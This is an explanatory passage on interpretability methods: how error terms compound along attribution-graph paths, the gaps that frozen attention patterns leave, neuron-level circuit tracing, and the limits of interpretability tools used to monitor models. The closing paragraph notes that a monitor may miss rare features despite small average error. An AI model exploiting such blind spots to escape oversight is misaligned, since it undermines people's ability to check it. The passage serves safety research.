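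Small errors can therefore compound. Suppose that at every step, 95 percent of the influence comes from features and 5 percent from error terms. Over a path of ten steps, $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 percent, of the influence passes only through features. One could therefore describe the same graph as 95 percent complete, measured per step, or about 60 percent complete, measured over the ten-step path.

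Freezing the attention patterns leaves a second part of the computation unexplained, and the error terms don't measure it. When a model completes a second "Harry" with "Potter", the graph can show that information came from the earlier "Potter", but not why a head attended there, because the method takes the pattern as given. The graph could therefore have tiny error terms and still miss the step that decided the answer. Kamath and colleagues' method of splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features fills part of this gap, but it has its own error term.

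Researchers can avoid the feed-forward errors by using the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features, because a layer's neurons reproduce its output exactly. Arora and colleagues traced how an ordinary model goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as going from the city to the state, and could change the model's answer by changing these neurons. However, a label like "city to state" may not cover everything that those neurons do.

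A 12 percent residual in Steerling-8B would mean something very different from a 12 percent error share in an attribution graph, because the residual leaves out everything before the final vector, while the error share leaves out how the model computes where to attend.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving more tractable. Anthropic's interpretability team already uses such tools as a basis for monitoring models, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. For monitoring, what the unexplained part of a prediction contains probably matters more than its average size, because a tool that accounts for 99 percent of the loss could still miss the rare feature it was built to detect.
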